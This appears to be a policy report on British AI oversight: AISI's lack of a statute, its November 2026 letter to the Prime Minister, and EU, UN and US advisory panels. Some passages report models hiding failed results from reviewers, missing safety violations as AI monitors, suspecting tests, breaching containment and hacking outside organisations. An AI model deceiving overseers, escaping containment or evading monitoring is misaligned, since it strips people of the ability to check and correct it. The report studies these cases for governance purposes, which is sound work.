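At the beginning of December 2026, the institute still had no statutory basis. The Prime Minister's Office named a bill that the government intended to pass, but it deals with the cyber security of essential services such as energy and water.

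The OBR also began work before it had a statute, but Parliament passed one within a year. AISI has gone three years without one. A large part of the reason is probably that the Chancellor had to reassure lenders in 2010, while no comparable group has been waiting for ministers to prove that AISI is independent. The companies that supply the models may even prefer the present arrangement, because they can withdraw from it.

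### The letter of 29 November 2026

On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. A four-page letter from AISI arrived the next day. On Monday he took it to the Liaison Committee of senior MPs, where he was due to answer questions.

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. AI might eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The two directors said they believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially serious harm, but added that they "remain highly uncertain".

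Some of their evidence came from the companies. Faisal reports that AI led 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. In September, OpenAI valued its research agents' work at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding pay in shares. These figures show how quickly companies are handing work to AI, but not how much sooner better models will arrive as a result. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, notes that people still set the research priorities and that progress could slow down or speed up.

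AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra bear more directly on oversight. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 percent of them, and in 51 percent when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It suspected it was being tested in 85 percent of runs. This makes the other results harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Companies increasingly rely on AI to check the work of other AI, so a reviewer that misses known violations is already a practical problem.

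The directors also warned that there were "no known methods" to ensure a model always acts as its developers intend. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham told the MPs that he would make the letter public that afternoon, while his office's account said he had asked AISI to publish it. Both published it. Downing Street posted its account at 3.14 pm and the AI Security Institute (2026) letter ten minutes later.

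Publishing the letter was immediately useful because anyone could check which words were the experts'. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, attributed to the letter the statement that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". But in the transcript Byrne (2026) posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, those words are the Prime Minister's own comment on the passage he had just read out. If the letter had stayed confidential, MPs would have had only Burnham's version.

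He then proposed four principles. People must keep control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps by working inside the companies. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes to build an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on these principles in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

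Byrne, whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, asked whether the companies would go along with this. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about its safety work. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. The official statement asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so for now they can decline both. Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) followed that evening.

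The government answered its advisers in a day, while the Climate Change Committee usually waits months for a reply. But the law did not require any of the steps that Burnham and AISI took.

| Step | AISI's letter of November 2026 | The Climate Change Committee's progress report |
|---|---|---|
| Writing it | No law required a letter | The Committee must report every year |
| Publishing it | The Prime Minister asked for publication | The Committee must put it before Parliament, in most years by 30 June |
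| Answering it | The Prime Minister chose to | The minister must respond to the points raised |
| Timing of the answer | The next day, by choice | 15 October, unless ministers make an order to extend it |
| Checking what happened | No law requires it | The Committee reports on progress again the next year |

This was also an easy case, because the government seems to have wanted the warning. Burnham told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and that the announcement had come out of conversations with AISI, the companies and other leaders. AISI had an explanatory article ready for the same day. This suggests that the announcement was planned, which is a sensible way to handle serious news and casts no doubt on what the directors wrote. That makes the episode weak evidence of how a government would treat a letter it did not want.

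Suppose the directors had written instead that a new model from a company about to build a large data centre in Britain had failed its safety tests, and that ministers should delay the deal. The Prime Minister could have thanked them and filed the letter without acting on it. MPs would not have known the letter existed, so they could not have asked for it.

Burnham's answer was also general. It set out what Britain wants from other governments and from companies, but not what Britain would do if a company went ahead with a system that nobody could reliably oversee. A legal duty to reply would at least let MPs point to that gap as an unanswered recommendation. Ministers might still say they will set out their plans in due course, as they often tell the Climate Change Committee.

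### Inside or outside the government

The letter reached the Prime Minister quickly, which is a good argument for keeping AISI inside government. The institute's directors could contact him on a Sunday, and he evidently trusted them enough to quote them to MPs on the Monday. An outside body might have spent those days agreeing the wording with its board. Models change within months, so an adviser close to ministers can be more useful than one that publishes a thorough annual report.

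An advisory body can work closely with government without being part of a department. The OBR works with the Treasury before each budget, but the law protects its control over the final forecast and its right to publish it. AISI's directors could have a similar right and still telephone Downing Street.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. AISI works with Britain's security agencies, and some of its tests draw on knowledge that should never be public. Those agencies may share more freely with colleagues in government than with an independent office whose purpose is to publish. The American nuclear safety board handles classified material under statute, but it has still had a dispute with the Energy Department over access. An AI assessor outside government could meet the same resistance from British departments unless its right to information were very clear.

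Companies may also be more willing to trust testers with an unreleased model, one of their most valuable secrets, if the testers have no duty to report what they find. If AISI had to publish every result, companies might share less, or share later. The events of September 2026 weaken this argument but do not refute it. Trust had been enough to get British testers early access for nearly two years, but it was not enough when the White House wanted otherwise.

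The case for independence starts from the government's mixed motives. Ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain and to supply its public services. On the day it renamed AISI in February 2025, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. There is no sign that this softened any result, but readers of a favourable report cannot check, and independence is partly for their benefit. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

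The small number of experts makes this harder. Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the Prime Minister on AI, chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and in 2026 he took a senior role at Anthropic. Onwurah called it a global lobbying role and asked how the government had judged that he could keep both positions. A statute could set rules on outside jobs and on moving between an assessor and the companies it tests. Strict rules would also leave fewer qualified people to do the work, and AISI already pays less than its competitors.

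Independence would matter most after a change of government or political mood. AISI's standing in late 2026 came from a Prime Minister who had put AI at the top of his agenda and a month of AI-assisted cyberattacks that made the subject hard to ignore. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also had ministers' enthusiasm at first, along with the promise of a statute. Later ministers became interested in other things, though they were not especially hostile to the Centre, and no law required them to keep listening to its advice.

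## 2023–2026: AI panels outside Britain and who must answer them

Britain's AI Security Institute has many testers but no statutory basis. The European Union and the United Nations have set up scientific panels under formal founding texts, but most of the panels' members have other jobs, and the panels have no test laboratories. Only the EU's panel can start a procedure that an authority must finish by a deadline, and the authority can end that procedure without publicly explaining why.

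### Sixty experts for the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the office on how to test models and which ones to treat as especially risky, and to warn it about dangers.

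Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its own investigative powers began a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could raise an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

The panel's members are fairly well insulated from the AI industry but much less so from the Commission. They may not work for an AI provider or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the secretariat publishes their declarations of interest. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), however, the Commission picks the members and, on the panel's recommendation, appoints the chair. The AI Office and the Commission's research service run the secretariat, which must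 agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Unwelcome advice is not a ground for dismissing a member, but terms last only two years, and the Commission can decline to renew them.

The roles of panel member and AI Office adviser also overlap. The European Commission lists Alessandro Abate as a member of the panel, and its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names him as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser.

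The regulation gives the panel no budget of its own. Members receive fees only for work the AI Office has requested, so any alert they prepare on their own initiative is unpaid. This is a poor incentive, because the alerts the office most needs may be ones it did not think to request.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. For example, three members might suspect that a new model could take over hospital computers with very little help from its user.

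Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's test for systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Commission can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Requiring only suspicion is sensible because the panel cannot run its own investigation.

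The three members will then want evidence, but the panel cannot demand documents from a company. It has to ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand them. A rapporteur, a member officially appointed to lead a task, must make the request, and at least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, must authorise it. The office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give the panel its reasons if it refuses. If the office agrees, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may see what the company sends. The other 57 members may therefore have to vote on an alert without reading the supporting documents.

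Issuing the alert requires a majority of all members, or 31 votes. The alert must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, so a reluctant office could take much longer.

The office must then either launch a measure or close the alert. Before launching one, it has to inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers to demand documents, examine a model directly, including its source code, and require the company to reduce a risk. In an extreme case, the office can have the model withdrawn from the market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual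 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the office closes the alert, the regulation does not require it to give reasons, even to the panel, although it must explain a refusal to request documents. The Act's drafters seem to have expected more, since the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a preamble only helps to interpret a law, and under Article 90 itself the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

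The EU has created a duty to decide rather than a duty to reply. The AI Office must reach a decision quickly but does not have to make it public. A British minister must respond publicly to the Climate Change Committee's report, but can take months to do so and promise very little.

### The first investigations

The Commission's public accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 do not mention a qualified alert, so the panel had probably not issued one. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for business secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but does not mention publishing alerts.

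The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, soon after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

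The panel discussed the incidents at a special meeting on 9 October and then supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

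The panel has already influenced an investigation through ordinary advice. An alert would have added little, because the office knew about the incidents and was acting on them. Alerts would matter more if the office had missed a danger, or preferred not to act on one during a trade dispute with Washington.

The EU now has a stronger right of access to models than Britain. It had sought Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. Since August the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse, but using the right of access takes skilled staff. Christoph cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In a November open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other signatories complained that the most demanding duties still depend on companies'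 own declarations.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members for three-year terms. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and publish a yearly summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The resolution gives them no right to inspect a model or see a company's records.

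The panel presents its yearly summary to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other interested groups. The resolution scheduled the first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments may respond on these occasions but are not required to.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face attack, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. According to its summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions were present together in a real system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel's default explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more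 worried that agents may develop their own goals from the way companies now train them, and may then deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable systems.

The panel produced the brief in about two months, which is quick for 40 people from every region, and it saved some time by releasing an unedited version. Governments could still ignore the brief without responding. The panel also depended on what the companies and other investigators chose to disclose.

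That same week the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called for the licensing of frontier AI in a speech to the UN Security Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The panel's reports are supposed to leave policy choices of this kind to governments. Even if licensing is a good idea, his speech gives a government that dislikes the panel's findings an excuse to dismiss them as campaigning.

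Bengio also sits on the EU panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Few people have his expertise, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but it makes agreement among the three bodies weaker evidence than if they were fully separate.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where governments agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI. The British government commissioned it and provided the secretariat through what is now AISI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominated experts to advise on the first full report, but the scientists who wrote it controlled the text.

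The International AI Safety Report has no basis in treaty or statute. It summarises published research and contains no original model testing or policy recommendations. Governments have no duty to respond to it or to say which findings they accept. The first full report came out shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, where leaders talked mostly about investment and opportunity. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

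Two short updates published in the autumn of 2025, between the full reports, partly dealt with the speed of AI development. More frequent reports give readers fresher evidence, but they do not make governments more likely to answer.

### The comparison with the climate panel

Politicians and researchers often call for an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess research on climate change, and its full assessments take five to seven years. Scientists write the reports, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

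This approval is slow, and delegates can soften the wording. But a government that has accepted a sentence in the summary will find it awkward to call the same sentence alarmist a year later, so approval before publication partly replaces a reply afterwards.

The AI bodies have dropped this step. That allowed the UN panel to publish its brief on Hugging Face in two months, but it also means that no government has endorsed the brief's findings.

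Climate policy also has a separate political forum, the yearly UN conference where governments negotiate. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments review their collective progress every five years, using the IPCC's reports among other evidence. Rules adopted in 2018 require each country to explain how that review informed its next climate plan. This is a weak, indirect duty to respond, and it comes from the political forum because the IPCC has no power to demand an answer. The UN has copied this separation for AI by creating both a panel and a Dialogue, but no similar rule connects them.

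There are good reasons to keep technical bodies separate from political forums. A technical body needs people with rare skills, and it may have to handle company secrets and publish within weeks. A political forum needs wide membership, because a country that had no say in an agreement has less reason to respect it. If one body does both jobs, diplomats may bargain over findings, and scientists may decide how much risk other people should accept. One drawback of separation is that each body can assume the other will follow up a warning.

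According to Christoph, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU already belong to a smaller technical group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is developing common testing methods. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU had backed a plan by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for a stronger international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body faces resistance from the United States, which opposes international regulation on the grounds that it would hold back innovation.

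### The United States

The closest American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It was set up without its own act of Congress and began testing companies' models through voluntary agreements. American officials have more informal power than their British colleagues, as the White House showed in September 2026 when it asked companies to let US officials test new models first. But CAISI is part of the executive branch, and it was founded without a right to a public answer.

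The White House has also asked companies to arrange their own scrutiny. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported these dates and the companies' names in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

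Auditors inside a company could see far more than the UN's scientists can. But the companies hire them, and a voluntary accord gives no official a legal duty to respond to their findings. Earlier in the year, the White House was reportedly considering an independent regulator for AI models, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 comes close to "comply or explain". When a committee that advises the President submits a public report to him, he or a delegate has a year to tell Congress what the government proposes to do, or why it will do nothing. That is a long time to wait for an answer about AI. The law seems to cover the National AI Advisory Committee, an outside group that Congress created to advise the President and the White House's AI office. It does not cover CAISI, which is a government office.

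California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and much sooner if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 the office must send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, but neither the governor nor the legislature has to respond.

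| Body or arrangement | Legal basis | Access to models | Reply duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | AI Act and a Commission regulation | Through the AI Office, which can demand it | None in public; the AI Office must act on an alert or close it within two weeks of receiving it complete |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | None | None |
| International AI Safety Report | British commission after the 2023 summit | None | None |
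| CAISI | Administrative decision | Voluntary agreements | None |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Depends on the companies | None |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | Act of Congress | None | Probably a report to Congress within a year |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | State law | None, but receives incident reports | None |

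## 2025–2026: Proposals for a statutory AI assessor, tested against the record

None of the AI bodies in Britain, Brussels, New York or Washington combines a statutory basis with a right to examine unreleased models and a government duty to respond publicly. British think tanks, campaigners and MPs have proposed ways to provide the first two, but they have mostly left out the duty to respond.

### What the proposals would set up

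The earliest proposal dates from September 2024, when ministers were drafting an AI bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended putting AISI on a statutory footing with "operational freedom and limited political control". AISI would develop ways of testing frontier models, promote common standards abroad and support outside assessors. It would not regulate, and it would leave many of the tests to a market of private assessors.

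The paper suggested the National Data Guardian as a model. The Guardian advises on the use of patients' records, is legally independent and leaves enforcement to another office. Health and care bodies must "have regard" to the Guardian's guidance. This obligation is weaker than a duty to reply because it requires no written response. The paper also cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning that an adviser without legal independence becomes less effective. It advised the government not to rush its bill, but two years later there was still no bill.

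In June 2025 the think tank Policy Exchange proposed an Office for Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed human ability. In the think tank's report, *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, Ed de Minckwitz (2025) warned that government structures did not suit the speed of technological change. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, the office would operate like the OBR, giving public bodies expert guidance and auditing how well the government was prepared. A separate council of AI ministers, one from each department, would write rolling five-year and ten-year plans.

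The comparison with the OBR overstates the similarity. A Chancellor needs the OBR's forecast to present a budget, but ministers could carry on without an audit of their preparedness, as Congress did without the Office of Technology Assessment's reports. Neither Policy Exchange's summary nor City AM's article mentions a government duty to respond to the audits.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further and proposes that AISI license frontier AI. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Data centres and cloud companies would need a separate licence if their computers could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need a licence too. A data centre running at exactly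 10^17 operations a second would need more than three years to reach 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover many sites that could not train a frontier model in any useful time.

ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities in models of any size, including escaping a test environment and improving other AI. An AI Security Board, advised by a scientific group, could order a shutdown. The ban on AI improving AI would now stop work that companies do every day, since AI led about a quarter of research and development at Anthropic by August 2026. The proposal does not require ministers to reply, perhaps because a regulator that can shut down a model has less need of such a duty.

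MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee produced the most recent plan. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), they began their inquiry on 13 October 2026 by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four AI companies, then AISI and government officials. They agreed their report four weeks later and published it on 18 November.

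The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work "invaluable" but stresses that AISI is "not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will learn about an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs wanted to strengthen AISI while leaving decisions about acceptable risk to a government accountable to Parliament.

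They recommended combining five approaches: laws aimed at known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Most of the ten gaps they found concern what companies have to do.

| Gap in British law or practice | What a purely advisory body could do about it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Suggest limits for politicians to choose |
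| No legal power to obtain models | Use the power, if Parliament grants it |
| No independent check of safety claims | Carry out the checks |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | Report on them |
| No evidence of safety before release | Judge the evidence, if companies must supply it |
| No mandatory incident reports | Analyse them, if companies must file them |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Recommend a halt |
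| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Warn ministers beforehand |
| Weak liability and redress | Very little |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Hear their evidence |

An advisory body with a legal right of access could largely close two of the ten gaps, those on access and independent checks. Closing the other eight requires duties on companies, rights for individuals or someone with the power to act. None of the ten gaps or five approaches concerns a duty on ministers to respond to AISI.

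By September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

### What the OBR and CBO already do on AI

If the OBR is the model, ministers might ask whether it could assess AI itself. Both the OBR and the CBO already study AI, but for its effects on the economy and public finances. In December 2024 the CBO published a report on how AI might affect growth, jobs, wages and the federal budget. The OBR considered AI as a possible source of faster growth when it reviewed its productivity forecast in 2025.

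The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites an OECD estimate that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. After ten years, output per hour would be about 4 percent higher than otherwise at the low end of that range and about 14 percent higher at the high end. Such estimates matter to a finance minister because tax revenue would differ greatly between the two cases, but they do not help anyone decide whether a new model can break into a hospital's computers.

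The OBR could add an AI disaster to its list of fiscal risks, next to pandemics and banking crises. It would then estimate what the disaster might cost the Treasury, but would need someone else to judge how likely it was. Neither office has the staff or laboratories to test models, and acquiring them would take the OBR far beyond its statutory duty to examine the public finances.

### Whether the assessor should also regulate

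The Tony Blair Institute and ControlAI disagree about whether the same organisation should both test and control AI models. The Tony Blair Institute argues that companies work openly with AISI because it cannot punish them. If a company could lose its licence over a bad test result, its engineers would have reason to bring a lawyer to every meeting. ControlAI argues that voluntary commitments leave a dangerous industry unregulated, so the organisation that understands the models should have power over them.

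Transport safety offers a good argument for keeping licensing separate from investigation. American accident investigators became freer to find that the Department of Transportation's own rules had contributed to a crash after Congress separated them from the department. If AISI licensed a model that later caused serious damage, it would have to judge its own decision when it reported on the incident.

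The argument about trust has weakened since 2024. In May of that year, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was already "concerned" by suggestions that AISI could not get access to unreleased models. AISI did gain early access later that year, but in September 2026 the White House asked companies to make AISI wait. AISI was not a regulator on either occasion. The Tony Blair Institute had also based its preference for light rules on its judgement that systems at the time posed limited risks to cyber and national security, and it accepted that a new regulator might eventually be needed.

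Parliament could instead give the assessor a legal right to examine models and leave penalties to a regulator or a court. Companies would then have to cooperate, and the assessor would have no licensing decisions to defend.

The government may soon acquire some of the necessary powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which otherwise deals mainly with essential services. In October 2026 it proposed a late change to the bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the change would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. An AI developer could count as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company built its systems on the developer's model. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

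Smith complained that the change came at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving MPs and peers very little time to examine it. Another concern is that ministers would decide when to inspect a company they might also be asking to invest in Britain. An independent assessor could tell the public whether ministers were using the power.

### A risk without a unit

Carbon budgets are measured in tonnes of greenhouse gas and CBO estimates in dollars, but AI risk has no comparable unit. This is a serious obstacle to an adoption rule or a procedural rule, because both need an agreed figure. For example, Parliament could not sensibly require a special vote when a model's risk passed a threshold without an agreed way to measure that risk.

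The AI Security Institute's own measure of cyber ability shows how quickly a useful test can become too easy. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates each task by how long it would take a human expert, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time. The longest task in the collection takes an expert 12 hours. By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

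The researchers also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, because without a cap models succeeded so often that the calculation became impossible. Carbon dioxide emissions, by contrast, do not become harder to measure when power stations improve. The cap keeps results comparable from year to year, but it understates what an attacker with more money could do.

Legislators could use computing power instead, as the EU and ControlAI do. Regulators can count training operations fairly easily, but the count measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the model can do. A later model might match an older one with far less training. And if a test score had direct legal consequences, companies would have a strong reason to train their models to do well on that test.

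A duty to respond requires much less precision. The nuclear safety board does not have to quantify the danger of a faulty electrical tester before the Energy Secretary must respond, and the OBR's 57 fiscal risks included many that it could describe but not measure. An AI assessor could report that a model had completed a simulated attack and recommend restricting access to it, and the minister could accept or reject the recommendation.

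A government's response on AI is harder to check than one on emissions because AI risk has no common unit. The Climate Change Committee can calculate how far a government falls short of a promised 65 percent cut in emissions, but people can argue for years about whether it delivered "stronger safeguards" for AI. An AI assessor would therefore have to recommend things that someone can observe, such as a law, a test or a date.

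### Evidence held by foreign companies

Most of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to companies based in the United States and China, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes these companies as outside British jurisdiction. A government duty to respond does not help if the assessor has too little evidence to write a useful report.

Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AISI can download and test these models without asking permission, but only after release, when anyone else can download them too and nobody can recall the copies. To test unreleased American models, it needs the developers' cooperation or a legal power.

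Britain has some influence over companies that want to sell there. The risk is that companies will release models later in Britain, or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7 percent of model releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all, as did 11 percent in the EU. Delay also affects security, because British companies need the newest models to find flaws in their own software.

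These figures don't show that a British access law would drive models away. Britain had no AI statute when companies held back that 7 percent, so they must have had other reasons. The EU's higher figure may reflect the AI Act or the EU's privacy and competition rules. Complying with a narrow duty to let one institute run tests could also cost a company less than complying with a licensing system like ControlAI's.

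Companies can limit scrutiny even after giving outsiders access, as Anthropic did with the redactions that Byrne raised with Burnham. Some of those redactions may have protected real secrets. But a right to test a model is much less useful if the company can edit the findings, so an access law would also have to specify who decides what to redact.

### Secret findings

An assessor would have to keep some test results secret, as AISI already does, but if it published very little, it would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary government department.

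The American nuclear safety board can already make secret recommendations, which the Energy Secretary must answer. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a small group of MPs and peers who read classified material about the intelligence agencies, is a suitable audience for secret findings. The assessor could publish its conclusions and send the dangerous details to that committee.

Ministers would be tempted to classify embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones. If the assessor found that a department had ignored a warning for six months, an official could argue that the finding revealed a vulnerability, even though it would not help anyone build a weapon. The Prime Minister can already keep sensitive material out of the Intelligence and Security Committee's published reports. Letting the assessor decide what is too dangerous to publish would reduce this problem, but the intelligence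 agencies might then share less with it.

Secrecy is a reason to restrict part of a report but not to leave it unanswered, because a minister can respond to a secret recommendation without repeating it.

### Experts who disagree

People who study AI safety disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs. Some expect AI to escape human control within years, while others think this fear distracts from discrimination and surveillance that already harm people. The two recent parliamentary reports reflect this difference, as one was mainly about dangerous capabilities and the other about equality, privacy and the right to a remedy.

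A statutory assessor could turn one group's view into the official view. Whoever appointed its first five or six leaders would largely decide whether it focused on extinction or biased hiring software. The OBR's critics make a similar complaint about its assumptions on public investment, even though economists have far more past data to draw on than AI assessors would.

The experts disagree less about the tests than about what follows from them. AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense can accept both that result and AISI's warning that the network was small and had no active defenders. People disagree when the result is used to predict what will happen to real companies, or what a model will do in three years.

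An assessor could therefore publish its test results separately from its forecasts, and let its members publish dissenting views. Ministers would still have to decide what to do. Disagreement gives the public a good reason to demand a reply from them, because doing nothing also means relying on someone's forecast.

### Staff from the companies

The dispute over Matt Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic was partly about whether commercially valuable information from ARIA could reach Anthropic. In her House of Commons letter to the AI minister, Chi Onwurah asked what would prevent this and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford stay out of particular decisions.

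ARIA funds research and does not assess models, so the dispute isn't direct evidence about AISI, but it does show how few people move among these jobs. City AM reported that Policy Exchange's plan for an independent office built on Clifford's recommendations, and that Kanishka Narayan, the minister who received Onwurah's letter, had endorsed the report. Nothing about this is improper, but a watchdog drawn from such a small group would struggle to look independent of it.

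The House of Lords report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the officials who oversee it. It called for better governance and transparency in the science department and at AISI. The Tony Blair Institute suggested that AI companies might help pay for safety testing, as companies do in many regulated industries. A fixed levy would be fairly safe from capture, unlike fees that a company could withdraw after a bad result.

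A complete ban on people from industry would also be a mistake. The October hearing depended on former employees who knew how OpenAI and Anthropic worked and had left over safety concerns. An assessor without such people might not know which records to request. The assessor would do better to publish its staff's interests, keep staff out of decisions about their recent employers, and pay them for a waiting period before they join a company they have tested. Paid waiting periods are expensive, but losing public confidence in every favourable report would be worse.

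### How far a model can move before the reply

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had put the doubling time at eight months.

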